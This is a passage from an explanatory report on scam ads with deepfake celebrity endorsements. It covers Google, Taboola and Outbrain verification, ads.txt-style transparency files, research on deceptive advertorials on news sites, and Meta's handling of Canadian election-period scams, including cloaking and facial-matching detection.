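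The check now covers more than the advertiser's name. According to Google's *Advertiser Verification*, a company's name must exactly match its registration document, including punctuation, and its address must match its papers. The company must also disclose any agency that uses the account, the owner of the web domain and the supplier of the product, with evidence of each relationship. Businesses in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare must show their licences.

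Google sets more lenient deadlines for the large buyers who use DV360. Under Google's *Advertiser verification*, advertisers selected for a check have 30 days to start and another 30 to finish, and Google pauses the account if they miss the deadline. An agency can also volunteer an advertiser for verification, and failing then has no consequences. This kind of fraud can do its damage well before 60 days are up. FizzCore's election-eve campaign in Germany, which ran through DV360, did so in under an hour and a half.

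Most of the ads people see on Google now come from verified advertisers. Marketing-Interactive puts the average at over 90%, in a programme covering more than 200 countries and territories, and PPC Land's *Google expands financial ad verification to 24 EU and EEA countries* gives a figure of over 98% for the European Union. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management describes the 90% as a share of advertisers, not of ads. Big brands buy so many ads that many small advertisers could remain unverified even if nine out of ten ads come from verified ones, and a fraudster needs only one new account at a time.

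A verified advertiser can also be a fraudster. Cavaglieri's *Scammer bypasses Google search as verified advertiser* describes one that had no connection to the phone company Vodafone, but that Google had verified as "Vodafone Finance Management", a name listed on Britain's company register as a Vodafone subsidiary. For three days in late January, apparently in 2024, the advertiser paid for ads at the top of Google's results for searches for Lyca Mobile, another phone company. The ads displayed Lyca's real web address but led to a copy of its site set up to steal card details.

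Those were search ads with no celebrity in them, so they aren't evidence that a verified advertiser got a fake endorsement onto a news site. But they do reveal a weakness in the check, because Google seemed to have confirmed that the company existed without confirming that the advertiser worked for it. Google would not tell Which? what steps it had taken. The verification may have helped the scammer, because a cautious person who looked up the advertiser would have found the name of a real phone company.

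Google now asks for evidence of business relationships, which should make this harder, but it accepts items such as a letter or an invoice, which a fraudster could forge. Google spelled out in *Updates to policy information related to Circumventing systems (November 2025)* (2025) that giving false information during verification breaks its rules, which gives it clear grounds to act once it discovers the lie.

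Some fraudsters don't need to lie about their identity. Beruku recounts how a group called Nephos7 registered a network of advertising agencies in the United States and Europe, with directors mostly in China. The companies legally existed, so their papers would have been genuine. Like Zirconium, the group kept spare agencies to use when a platform banned one. Checking each company separately would not be enough to catch such a group, but a platform could catch it by comparing directors, addresses and payment details across accounts.

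Even an imperfect check can reduce the number of scams. Reuters reports that in Meta's own tests, scam ads fell by as much as 29% in places that made verification compulsory, although a Meta spokesman said verification is "not a silver bullet".

### Checking for a licence

Advertisers of investment scams face a second check in Britain, because Google requires financial advertisers to show that the FCA has authorised them. Harris announced the rule in *Further measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* (2021), and Google began enforcing it on September 6, 2021. It also applies to advertisers targeting people who seem to be looking for financial services. An affiliate marketer can still advertise without its own authorisation if an FCA-authorised firm approves its ads and submits its web addresses to Google.

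MoneySavingExpert (2021), the website Martin Lewis founded, noted that the rule originally left out cryptocurrency ads, which were subject to other checks that only sometimes included FCA verification. Many of the fake Lewis ads were selling cryptocurrency.

Another problem is deciding which ads are financial. The consumer group Which? said in *Google tightens rules to stamp out scam ads* (2021) that it had reported ads with fake phone numbers for Revolut, a payments company, three times in one year. It suspected that Google had not classed the scammers as financial advertisers. The same could happen with an ad like the Lewis one, where the reader had to click twice to reach anything resembling a financial service. The Branson ad was about diabetes, so a requirement to hold a financial licence would not have applied to it.

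Google has since tightened the rule. Google's *Continued investment in measures to help fight financial fraud in the UK* extended the FCA requirement to debt services and said the policy had led to "a pronounced decline" in reports of financial scam ads, without giving a figure. From September 2023, Google (2023) also required the account to include a contact who uses the authorised firm's email domain. A fraudster might previously have been able to copy a real firm's details from the FCA's public register, but would now also need access to the firm's email or help from an employee.

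For news sites, the most important part of the policy is an exemption. Google's *Financial Services Verification*, as it stood in January 2026, applied to every ad format but said that DV360 and Authorized Buyers accounts "don't need to get verified at this time". Authorized Buyers is the programme that lets other companies' buying systems bid in Google's ad exchange. Together, they are major routes into open display advertising. A small investment firm buying a banner through an ordinary Google Ads account therefore has to prove that it is authorised, while a DV360 customer can buy space on the same newspaper's website without doing so.

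DV360 customers still have to obey Google's rules on financial ads, but they don't have to provide this proof in advance. Google had the same exemption in Australia as of May 2026. It does not give a reason, but it may be that these accounts mostly belong to agencies and large companies that Google already has contracts with. However, Zirconium and Nephos7 posed as agencies to get this kind of access. Google also isn't clearly moving towards closing such gaps. In August 2026, it announced in its *2026 Authorized Buyers releases archive* (2026) that these buyers would not need its certification to advertise gambling in the open auction.

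Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wants large platforms to make similar checks. Its *Ensuring account integrity* proposes that they vet advertising accounts and confirm that financial advertisers can lawfully advertise. But the proposals are based on the Online Safety Act, which does not cover ads on news sites.

### Checking the ad and the page behind it

Separately from the identity and licence checks on advertisers, Google reviews each ad's headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination, usually within one business day. The ad can run once it passes, and editing it triggers another review.

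The landing page is harder to control because it is on the advertiser's server. A fraudster can submit an ad that leads to a harmless page, wait for approval and then replace the page without changing the ad. Cloaking achieves the same thing without the wait. Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, based on interviews with people who have worked on safety at online services, lists the stages where fraud can arise, including what happens after someone leaves the platform. The Branson deepfake was on the landing page, so a reviewer who saw only the ad would have seen a dubious promise about blood sugar but not the video.

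Google's rule against fake endorsements covers both the ad and its destination. Search Engine Land's *Google announces Misrepresentation policy update* reports that from March 2024 Google prohibited advertisers from impersonating public figures, or falsely implying their endorsement, to get money or information from people. Google suspends accounts without warning if they break this rule. Google's *Unacceptable business practices* gives the example of AI-generated videos in which popular YouTubers seem to endorse a get-rich-quick scheme. It advises advertisers to get permission from any public figure they feature and to be able to prove they have it.

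On November 11, 2026, Google added that such an ad breaks the rule even if it is labelled as AI-generated. Rijo (2026), in *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension*, notes that this did not change enforcement and that Google's notice did not address parody or celebrities who have agreed to an AI version of themselves. The clarification probably matters more to careless marketers than to criminals, who have little reason to label their deepfakes.

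Google says that it permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts under the new rule, and that reports of this kind of scam ad fell by 90% in 2024. The suspensions probably contributed to the drop. But an ad is reported only if someone recognises it as fake and tells Google, and a reader who sees one on a newspaper's website may complain to the newspaper instead. More convincing deepfakes could also lead to fewer reports.

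The figures for 2025 have a similar limitation. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 602 million ads removed under the policies most closely related to scams and 4 million accounts suspended for scam-related activity. Across all its policies, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, over 99% of them before anyone saw them, so people could have seen as many as 83 million. The total includes only ads that Google caught, so a successfully cloaked ad would not appear in it.

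Taboola's published rules also cover more than the ad itself. *Prohibited Campaign Practices* applies to titles, thumbnails, web addresses and landing pages. *Landing Page Policies* lets the company refuse a campaign it suspects would harm publishers or readers, even if no specific rule forbids it. *Restricted Content, Products, and Services* requires advertisers of restricted products to follow the law in every place they target.

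People do some of this checking. MediaNews4U quotes Taboola's chief executive, Adam Singolda, as saying that a team works around the clock on compliance and that AI alone will never be enough to review content. But Taboola acknowledged in April 2025 that "some content may occasionally bypass our checks", in reply to a complaint on the website of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints.

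Outbrain, which merged with the advertising company Teads in 2025 and now uses that name, similarly reserves the right in its *Advertiser Guidelines* to reject or block any content for any reason. Teads' *Financial Products Specific Guidelines* contains much stricter rules. In Spain, advertisers must prove that the regulator has registered an investment product, and in the Netherlands, Teads bans ads for investment products. A ban is easier to enforce than a licence check because the reviewer doesn't need to work out whether the advertiser is genuine. But it also shuts out honest investment firms, and a fraudster can still try to disguise the ad as news.

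Both networks had the power to refuse the three ads that got through, so the weakness was probably in detecting the fraud rather than in what their rules allowed.

### Naming the sellers and the buyers

The advertising industry has also tried to make the chain easier to trace. In 2017 its technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab, introduced ads.txt, a file that a publisher puts on its website to list the companies that may sell its ad space. Outbrain's *Standard Partner Distribution Terms* expands the name to "authorized digital sellers text file". Each line gives a selling company's web domain, the publisher's account number with that company, and whether the publisher controls the account directly or has authorised a reseller.

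The file helps protect advertisers from fraudsters who offer space on a worthless site while claiming that it belongs to, for example, the *Daily Mail*. A demand-side platform can check the *Daily Mail*'s list and reject any offer from a company that isn't on it.

Sellers.json, which followed in 2019, is a file in which a supply-side platform or exchange lists the businesses whose space it sells and shows whether each is a publisher or another intermediary. A buyer can trace the space back to the publisher by combining the two files with a record, attached to each bid request, of the companies that have handled the sale. However, some sellers keep their names confidential.

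Ads.txt became standard among publishers that sell space by auction, largely because Google and other big buyers stopped bidding through sellers missing from a publisher's list. Most large exchanges adopted sellers.json too. But neither file stops fake endorsements. Both help confirm that the ad space is real, which helps a scammer who wants to appear on a trusted newspaper's site as much as it helps an honest advertiser.

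Buyers.json, which IAB Tech Lab proposed in 2021, would provide the missing information about who bought each ad. A demand-side platform would publish a list of the advertisers and agencies that buy through it, and a companion record would accompany each bid to show which of them were involved in buying the ad. A publisher that found a fake endorsement could then block the ad's buyer instead of an entire supply-side platform, and warn other publishers. Beruku similarly called for a way to trace each ad to its buyer and to the platforms that handled it.

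There is little sign that buyers.json has caught on the way the other two files did, and the incentives help explain why. Sellers had to list themselves to get advertisers' money. Publishers could force buyers to do the same only by turning down bids from platforms that don't publish a list. A newspaper that did this alone would lose income while its competitors kept theirs. Agencies may also prefer not to reveal their clients.

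The file would be only as reliable as the identity checks behind it. Nephos7's agencies could have appeared in it under their registered names, and the advertiser in the Lyca Mobile case might have appeared as a Vodafone company. Even so, the file would still have given publishers a name to block and investigators a way to connect ads that ran on different sites.

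## How common deceptive ads are on news sites, and whether the setting makes them convincing

Nobody publishes a full record of who buys the ads on news sites, so researchers have to count the deceptive ones themselves. Papadogiannakis and colleagues visited the sites and followed the ads, while Confiant uses the security software it sells to publishers. Both found many deceptive ads, but neither published a count of AI-generated endorsements, so their figures mostly show how easily deceptive ads can reach readers.

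### Article-style ads on 450 news sites

In September 2024, Papadogiannakis and colleagues chose news sites from 59 countries using rankings by SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic. They took the five most popular sites in each country and others that were rising or falling in the rankings, then kept the 450 for which SimilarWeb also listed traffic figures and a headquarters. These sites had between about 150,000 and 3.6 billion visits a month.

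An automated browser visited every site on the list 15 times between October 2024 and February 2025, five times from the United States and five from each of two EU countries. At each site it opened the home page and five other pages picked at random, accepted all cookies, waited for the ads to load and scrolled to the bottom. It collected 186,124 distinct ad addresses, which the researchers then opened to see where a click would take a reader.

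They looked for what they call problematic advertorials, pages that resemble articles and show signs of deception, such as invented testimonials. A page counts only if both stages of their classifier flag it.

The structural stage checks whether a page is built like an article-style ad. The researchers manually reviewed 850 landing pages and noted recurring pieces of code, such as the blocks that hold customer reviews or imitation Facebook comments. They also collected 103 phrases from the small print of such pages in seven languages, including admissions that the page is not a news article.

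The domain stage estimates whether the website hosting the page is suspicious. It uses the size of the page and ratings from 19 services, such as VirusTotal and ScamAdviser, that assess websites for fraud, malware and similar risks. Two people labelled 1,000 ads and agreed on 977. The researchers used these labels to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

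The whole system was tested on 731 previously unseen landing pages, of which people had labelled 229 as advertorials and 502 as ordinary ads. It caught about 137 of the advertorials (60% recall) and flagged none of the ordinary ads (100% precision).

The system raised no false alarms but missed many ads, so the results are a lower bound. Dividing the number of affected sites by the system's 60% recall would not give the true number, because a site counts if it carried even one flagged ad. The system would probably catch a site with ten scam ads despite missing four in every ten. It is more likely to overlook sites that carried only one or two, or whose ads were in a language missing from the phrase list, such as French or Japanese. The test sample may also have been unusual. At least 14% of its addresses led to flagged pages, compared with 5% or 6% in the full collection, so recall for the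 full collection could be higher or lower.

The perfect precision also doesn't show that the ads were deceptive, because the reviewers judged only whether a page was an article-style ad, not whether it cheated anyone. The evidence of deception comes mostly from the domain ratings, but a new domain may get a poor rating even if it hasn't been used to defraud anyone.

| Visiting from | Sites reached | Sites with problematic advertorials | Domains hosting them |
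|---|---|---|---|
| First EU country | 435 | 151 (34.7%) | 93 |
| Second EU country | 437 | 160 (36.6%) | 88 |
| United States | 429 | 157 (36.6%) | 223 |

Just over a third of the 450 sites carried these ads for each of the three locations where visitors appeared to be, and 193 sites (43%) carried them for at least one. American visitors saw them on about as many sites as Europeans did, but the ads shown to Americans led to more than twice as many different domains.

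The publisher's location made more difference. About 23% of sites headquartered in Europe carried the ads, compared with 43% in Asia and 42% in North America. A site's popularity made almost no difference. The ads appeared on the sites of *The Guardian*, CNN and Euronews, and more than a quarter of the affected sites were among the world's 2,000 most popular websites of any kind. Readers therefore can't expect to avoid the ads by sticking to well-known outlets.

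Taboola served about 64% of the ads the study found and Outbrain about 31%, so better checks at these two companies alone could have stopped around 95% of them. The study doesn't compare these shares with the number of ads each network places overall, so they don't show that either company is more careless than its rivals.

Some campaigns ran on many news sites. Visitors from one EU country saw ads for a single domain on 116 of them. The domain's home page was an unused template, while its other pages held several advertorials. When someone tried to order a product, the site asked for a name, address and phone number and said a representative would be in touch. The forms that supply investment call centres with new victims work in much the same way.

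Seven websites selling weight-loss products presented the same comments as evidence, with identical usernames, order and timestamps. Many pages carried disclaimers identifying them as ads, but seldom where a reader would notice. The median disclaimer was 96% of the way down the page, and 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than web accessibility guidelines recommend.

About 44% of the domains promoted health products or services, and health, shopping and household goods together made up around 85%, so most of these ads were not for investments. The researchers did not count synthetic endorsements, and their method probably misses many of them. Scammers have no reason to include small print in a fake BBC article admitting that it is an ad, so the page lacks one of the main features the structural stage checks for. Cloaking could also have hidden fraudulent pages from the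 automated browser.

The study is therefore strong evidence that misleading ads for health and household products reach a large share of news sites, but it offers little evidence of how common fake celebrity endorsements are there. The two kinds of ads do overlap. Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2025) describes a group it calls GoulashPoison, whose ads resembled typical investment scams until it switched to health products in late April 2025. A study that sorted ads by product could have classified the same group differently from one month to the next.

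### One impression in 133

Confiant measures ads as they load on real people's devices, which avoids some of the problems of using an automated browser. Its *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of "premium" websites and apps, found that one ad impression in 133 during 2025 was dangerous or highly disruptive.

The figure comes from a company that sells protection against such ads and so benefits from alarming numbers. It also covers much more than scams, combining security violations, such as malware, stolen passwords and deepfake ads, with quality violations, such as large files that slow the page down and sound that plays automatically. An honest car ad could count as a violation if its file were too large.

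Confiant's edition for the first half of 2025 put security violations at 0.32% of impressions and quality violations at 0.96%, for a headline figure of 1.28%, or one impression in 78. Confiant then narrowed its definition of a quality violation to cases in which it confirmed an intervention, so the later figure of one in 133 doesn't show that ads had become cleaner. It also added some new threats to the security count, but maintains that the security rates remain comparable with earlier years. If the security rate stayed near 0.32% for the whole year, security violations made up less than half of the violations in the later figure.

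Fake endorsements are hard to separate out in either count. Confiant's glossary lists deepfake ads under security, but gives fake celebrity endorsements as an example of "misleading claims", which it lists under quality. An AI-generated video of Martin Lewis and a photoshopped picture of him could therefore be counted in different totals, even if they led to the same fraud.

For a reader who sees 30 ads a day, Confiant's rates work out as follows:

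| Rate | Share of impressions | How often the reader would meet one |
|---|---|---|
| All violations, 2025 | 1 in 133 | Every 4 to 5 days |
| Security violations, first half of 2025 | 1 in 313 | Every 10 days |
| Security violations on the worst supply-side platform | 1 in 68 | Every 2 to 3 days |
| Security violations on the best supply-side platform | 1 in 20,000 | Every 22 months |

The 300-fold gap is between Google, the worst platform at 1.46%, and the best, which Confiant does not name, at 0.005%. Google's rate had risen from 0.88% in the previous half-year, after criminals used a hijacked campaign to promote fake Google Ads and Google Authenticator sites. Those ads did not involve celebrities. Still, the last two rows suggest that a reader's risk depends heavily on which platforms a publisher uses, which the reader has no practical way of knowing.

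Activity also comes in bursts that these averages don't show. On its worst day, one platform had a security rate of 7.39%, or about one ad in 14. The reader's browser also seems to matter. The rate was 1.37% for Firefox users and 0.25% for Chrome users, though Confiant thinks differences between the two groups explain part of the gap. Confiant's software blocks some of the ads it counts, so readers of the sites it protects probably see fewer than the table suggests.

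The campaign most relevant to fake endorsements, which Confiant calls EmeryGaze, used AI-generated video to make politicians, journalists and other public figures appear to recommend trading platforms. The ads targeted older people with stories about pensions or social security. The landing pages imitated news outlets and contained invented interviews with local figures, and from there victims reached the scammers directly.

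Confiant describes two competitors of EmeryGaze. FaiKast emerged in 2024 and hid its scam pages behind harmless ones offering financial tips or wellness advice. Up481 concentrated its ads in short periods and particular countries. It hosted one of its deepfakes on YouTube, where the video was still available when Confiant published its findings.

Confiant says that investment scams of this kind ran continuously through 2025, but doesn't say how many impressions they had. It describes all six of the main threats it lists as "continuous", so the word can't be used to compare their size. The reader who encounters a security violation every ten days could go for months without seeing a fake endorsement. A retired person in Germany might see several in a week, because EmeryGaze was paying to reach people like that.

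### Does a trusted page make an ad more believable?

People in advertising think the setting makes ads more convincing. After more than thirty interviews with people who sell, write, produce and distribute native ads, Columbia Journalism Review reported that the ads borrow credibility. The interviews are good evidence of why companies pay for these ads, but weaker evidence that the ads work, because the people interviewed are in the business of selling them. Papadogiannakis and colleagues mention that advertorials are 81% more effective than traditional ads, but that figure comes from a company's guide to writing advertorials.

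Penn State's *Native advertising may create negative perceptions of media outlets* describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the claim. About 500 people read the same article about the best holiday destinations. The researchers varied whether it appeared in the *New York Times* or on BuzzFeed, and whether the sponsor was Marriott or the budget hotel chain Super 8. In an earlier test, people had found the *Times* and Marriott more credible. Some participants received an explanation of native advertising first.

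Participants who had no explanation rated the article and the outlet more highly when a credible company sponsored the article in a credible outlet. Those who had the explanation tended to prefer a mismatch, such as Super 8 in the *Times*. Mu Wu, one of the researchers, suggested that people who are thinking about persuasion expect to see Marriott in the *Times*, so a less obvious sponsor surprises them.

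This supports the claim about trusted pages, at least for readers who aren't thinking about advertising. A fake Martin Lewis ad on a major news site also combines two trusted names, and few people who see it will have just been taught about native advertising. But Penn State gives no effect sizes, and rating a travel article highly is very different from sending money to a stranger.

Two other experiments suggest that the setting matters, though neither compared trusted and distrusted outlets. *A Platform Penalty for News* (Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues, 2022) found that people judged information to be less credible when they saw it on Facebook. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. A scam might therefore seem more credible on a news site than on Facebook, but the experiment tested news rather than ads.

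*The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (2023) reports a much larger test, on the scale of a million, inside a working news service. The service included high-quality articles for one group of users. That group clicked on ads more often, more of the clicks led to a purchase or similar result, and sales rose. This evidence is valuable because it measures behavior rather than survey answers. However, the test compared better and worse articles within one service, and readers may have clicked more because good articles held their attention, without trusting the ads more.

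Readers may also pay little attention to which outlet's page they are on. In an American survey experiment with 800 adults, which Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite, participants read an article laid out as a page from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or Vox. Soon afterwards they tried to pick the outlet from a list of five. Only 40% of those shown a newspaper page and 27% of those shown the Vox page chose correctly. A page may therefore gain trust simply by looking like news. If so, a fraudster's imitation news page would benefit in the same way as the real site that carried the ad.

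### Whether readers notice

The 800-person experiment mainly tested whether people recognise an advertisement written as an article. Most participants saw an article about online banking that Bank of America had sponsored, with labels that varied in wording and prominence. Only 9% recognised it as advertising.

Clearer labels helped, but not much. When the label was "partner content", 3.4% of people recognised the ad as advertising. That rose to 9.8% for "sponsored content" and 12% for a label that identified it as a paid advertisement and named the bank. Each extra year of age reduced the odds of recognising the ad by about 3%, so a 70-year-old had roughly 40% of the odds of a similar 40-year-old. EmeryGaze was trying to reach older people.

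Native recommendation ads may be easier to spot than what the experiment tested, because they sit in a separate box and usually have their own label. The experiment better reflects what happens after the click, when the reader sees a whole page that looks like journalism.

People seem easier to persuade when they don't realise they are looking at an ad. Health ads made up much of what Papadogiannakis and colleagues found in their study, and they also cite experiments on health advertising by Kim and Hancock. In these experiments, article-style ads were more persuasive than traditional ones because they were less likely to make people think of advertising. People who did recognise them as ads were less inclined to follow the advice.

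Warnings can help. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*, again found that labels often fail, but had more success with inoculation, which means teaching people about a persuasion technique before they encounter it. The explanation in the Penn State experiment worked similarly. A warning about native advertising might therefore also protect readers from fake endorsements, but only if they saw it before the ad.

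### Whether the famous face persuades

None of these experiments tested a fake celebrity endorsement or combined a deepfake with a news setting, so they can't show how much more convincing a deepfake is when it appears beside real journalism.

Individual cases show that deepfake endorsements can convince people without appearing on a news site. Which? describes a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast, whom it calls Karen. She saw a Facebook ad in which Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, and the broadcaster Piers Morgan appeared to discuss investment bonds. Later that day she saw Martin Lewis apparently promoting the same bonds. She took both for real news stories and entered her contact details. Within days, two supposed bond traders called to offer her cryptocurrency investments, and she lost £2,350.

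Karen had professional experience of crime and was not on a news site when she saw the ads. They may have persuaded her partly because two separate "reports" seemed to confirm each other. But we can't tell from her case how many people saw the same videos and ignored them.

A scammer can make money even if nearly everyone ignores the ads. Confiant's estimate of FizzCore's earnings in Germany assumed only about one victim for every 6,700 impressions.

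Because so few people who see a scam ad fall for it, the effect of a trusted page is hard to measure. Suppose that moving an ad to a respected newspaper raised the number of victims from one to two in every 6,700 impressions. The scammer's income would double, but an experiment with 500 people would almost certainly miss the change. Small experiments can detect shifts in average trust, but the fraud depends on the few people who trust the ad enough to act on it.

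### What publishers lose

The evidence is clearer that these ads can damage a publisher's credibility, at least when readers notice them. In the 800-person experiment, people who recognised the article as advertising rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7 on average. Those who didn't recognise it gave 4.46, and those who saw it as an ordinary article with a display ad gave 4.39. The gap between the first two groups was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single article.

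Some of that gap may reflect differences between the readers, because the researchers could control which label people saw but not whether they noticed it. Those who noticed were younger and better educated on average. They also felt more warmly towards journalism in general, at 60 out of 100 compared with 51, so they don't seem to have distrusted the press to begin with.

Penn State researchers likewise found that people thought less of an outlet when they knew its content was native advertising, while the sponsor's reputation didn't suffer. Wu attributes this to people expecting a company to promote itself but the news media to be neutral. If readers react to scams the same way, a newspaper could lose trust over an ad it didn't write or choose.

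The evidence is less clear on whether a good reputation protects a publisher. Amazeen and Muddiman found that native advertising harmed views of both established and online-only publishers, but harmed views of the online-only ones more. The 800-person experiment found no significant difference between the two newspapers and Vox.

Those experiments used sponsored articles on the publisher's own page. *Guilt by association* tested "chumboxes", the industry's nickname for boxes of recommendation ads, which are closer to what Taboola and Outbrain sell. In two controlled experiments, the boxes reduced the credibility of both the article and its source when readers were more motivated to read the article. Publishers that run these boxes may therefore lose the most credibility with the readers who care most about their work.

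In interviews for *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), readers described ads for diet pills as dubious and mentioned "tricks" to repair eyesight, which sound a lot like the eye-test ad that Which? found on the *Daily Mail*'s website. Experts criticised sites whose ads looked like articles. These readers and experts were judging the sites by their ads. Readers who notice a bad ad may lose faith in the newspaper, while others may trust the ad because of where it appeared, as the theory of borrowed trust predicts.

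*Native Advertising in Online News* describes how publishers must balance clicks on ads against the trustworthiness of their sites. Clicks have the advantage because they bring quick, measurable revenue, while a loss of trust is gradual and hard to trace to any one ad. A reader who believes a fake endorsement also has no reason to think less of the newspaper until they lose money, and by then they may not remember which site the ad was on.

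## Canada 2025: what automated detection catches and what platforms remove

During Canada's federal election campaign in the spring of 2025, scammers put the names and logos of CBC, CTV and the *Toronto Sun* on Facebook ads for fake investment platforms. The ads did not run on the outlets' own websites, but the case is still useful for understanding ads on news sites because researchers recorded what Facebook removed and what came back.

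The researchers, from Canada's Media Ecosystem Observatory, found the ads by scrolling through Facebook, following up tips from the public and searching for posts in which people warned each other. In *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI* (2025), Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues explain that Meta's ad library was little help. It gives the number of impressions only for ads about politics and social issues, and most of these advertisers had not declared their ads political. Ads not declared political also disappear from the library when Meta takes them down.

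By April 18, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues had found more than 40 Facebook pages running the ads. A week later, they put the number at 83 in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (2025). The true number was probably higher, since Facebook decides which ads each person sees.

Seven of the videos in the ads were deepfakes of the prime minister, Mark Carney, most of them styled as CBC or CTV broadcasts. The ads linked to fake articles that asked for contact details and a first payment of about C$350. One of the advertised platforms was again called Quantum AI. The scammers also used quotes from a genuine CBC article and altered a genuine CBC video from TikTok, so someone who searched for a quote might have found it in real coverage. Paid imitations of CBC stories could appear on Facebook even though real ones couldn't, because Meta bans Canadian news from its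 platforms.

In a survey of 2,656 Canadians, 24% said they had seen a post or web page imitating a news source in the past month, and another 24% were unsure. Of those who had seen one, 60% said they recognised it as fake immediately, and the rest said they realised later. The question was about imitation news in general, although Lavigne and colleagues described the result as one in four Canadians encountering "these fake ads". The survey also couldn't count people who never realised they had been fooled.

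One page, Money Mindset, did declare its ads political, so some of its costs are public. It paid US$300 to $399 to show a Carney deepfake 5,000 to 6,000 times. That is roughly $50 to $80 per thousand impressions, close to the $90 that Confiant estimated FizzCore could afford in Germany. The scammers wanted money rather than votes. In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy judged the immediate effect of AI-generated misinformation on the election to be low.

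### What Meta removed, and what came back

Meta had disabled about 40% of the first group of pages by April 16. On April 24, Lavigne and colleagues found that it had removed 41% of the larger group by the morning and 55% by the end of the day. The share removed fell each morning as new pages started advertising, and rose as people reported them.

Meta's overall record may be better than this, because the count leaves out pages the company removed before the researchers could find them. But even removing a page the same day may be too late to protect people. Money Mindset's five ads each ran for between one and four hours.

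The videos also kept appearing after the pages were gone. The researchers saw the same fake CBC broadcast on April 10, 11, 13 and 16, and a fake CTV one on April 10, 11 and 22. Each time, the scammers had changed the video slightly, for example by zooming in or adding black bars. They did this with videos that Meta said it had taken down.

Small edits like these defeat a common way of blocking known files. A platform can calculate a hash, a string of characters that identifies a file, and reject any upload with the same hash. But changing a single pixel produces a different hash. Software that compares what the videos look like would be much harder to evade, and Lavigne and colleagues argue that Meta should use it.

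The researchers also tested how hard it would be to detect the ads automatically. In less than an hour, they wrote a script for Llava:7b, a free AI model that can interpret images and run on a laptop. They gave it each of 90 screenshots three times and took the majority answer. They report that it identified political content with 94% accuracy, missing three cases, and politicians' likenesses with 90% accuracy, missing seven. It recognised some politicians even when the scammers had added injuries to their faces.

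This is good evidence that Meta didn't have to rely on advertisers to declare their ads political. If it had classified these ads correctly, the advertisers would have faced the identity check it requires for political ads. But the model wasn't used to detect fraud, and a genuine Carney campaign ad should have received the same labels. The test was also small. Meta reviews millions of ads a day, and a 2% false alarm rate would produce 20,000 mistakes for every million.

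### Where a check can catch the ad

A platform's first opportunity to catch a scam is the advertiser's account. Cloaking does little to hide the account, because it disguises the ad or the landing page. In Canada, three-quarters of the pages that the researchers examined had fewer than ten followers, many had been created that year, and none gave a Canadian location. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, Facebook users in Ukraine ran many of the pages, and users in countries including Vietnam, Angola and the United States ran others. None of these signs proves fraud, since an honest new business may also have few followers, but together they give a platform good reason to look more closely at a page that uses CBC's logo.

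Scammers can get around account checks by renting an account with a better history. Meta (2026) sent legal warnings to eight former business partners over services that included renting out access to trusted accounts. Scammers also still use fake accounts. In December 2026, the European Commission criticised Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) for lacking measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

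Next, the platform can examine the ad itself. Facebook stores an ad's images and videos on its own servers, so it has the same file that people see. An ad on a news site may load from a server the scammer controls, which can send reviewers a different picture. This cloaking can defeat the check more easily on a news site than on Facebook.

An ad can evade a filter even without cloaking. Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* describes 310 scam campaigns that the security company found on Meta's platforms in at least 25 countries in February and March 2026. In some of them, the scammers replaced letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. A filter searching for a word's usual spelling may then miss it, although people can still read it normally.

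Cloaking does the most damage on the landing page. Lavigne and colleagues opened one address from a Canadian connection and got a fake article about Jagmeet Singh, the leader of the New Democratic Party. From the United States, Mexico, Argentina, France, Croatia and Hong Kong, the same address led to a 2015 article about a musical performance. A reviewer outside Canada would have had no reason to reject the page. A Canadian connection would have revealed this fake article, but a scammer's server can also look for other signs that a visitor is a reviewer.

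In the campaigns Bitdefender found, the ads displayed the address of a real news outlet or shop, or even google.com, but a click sent people through a series of redirects to the scam. In Italy the scammers used the websites of real restaurants in Florence, so an automated check of the displayed address would have found a real restaurant's website. About a dozen of the 310 campaigns targeted Canada. One used an invented CBC interview in which the head of Royal Bank walked out, so the scammers were still copying CBC on Facebook almost a year after the election.

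Meta says it now uses AI to detect cloaking, but it hasn't published figures on how well this works. Another approach is to look for features the hidden pages share. Lavigne and colleagues report that the fake CBC articles loaded their design and some of their text from the same few addresses. Once someone has obtained one real scam page, a search for those addresses could uncover others.

The last opportunity to detect a scam ad is in the reader's browser. Cloaking is weakest here because the scammer has to show the real page to the intended victim. Confiant's software works at this stage on publishers' sites, although the 300-fold gap the company found between supply-side platforms suggests that earlier filtering matters a lot. Software on a newspaper's page can inspect the ad as it loads, but the landing page opens on another site after the reader clicks.

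### Matching the face

A platform can also check who appears in the ad. Meta began testing facial recognition for this in 2024. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) describes the process:

1. Automated systems review the ad's text, images and video. If they suspect a scam that uses a public figure at risk of impersonation, the ad goes on to the next step.
2. The system turns the face in the ad into an embedding, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with embeddings from the public figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures.
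3. If the faces match and Meta decides the ad is a scam, Meta blocks it. It deletes the facial data from the ad whether or not there was a match.

The comparison can work on a deepfake, a photoshopped image or a stolen photograph, which gives it an advantage over software that looks for traces of AI. But a match can't show whether the person agreed to appear, so Meta still has to decide whether the ad is a scam.

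In September 2025 Meta reported that, in testing, facial recognition had more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads the company detected and removed. User reports of these ads, as a share of all ad impressions, fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of the year. The test result is better evidence for facial recognition than the fall in reports, because Meta introduced several measures during those six months and doesn't say how much each contributed to the fall. The Canadian campaign took place in the same period, so reports could fall worldwide even as scam ads surged in one country.

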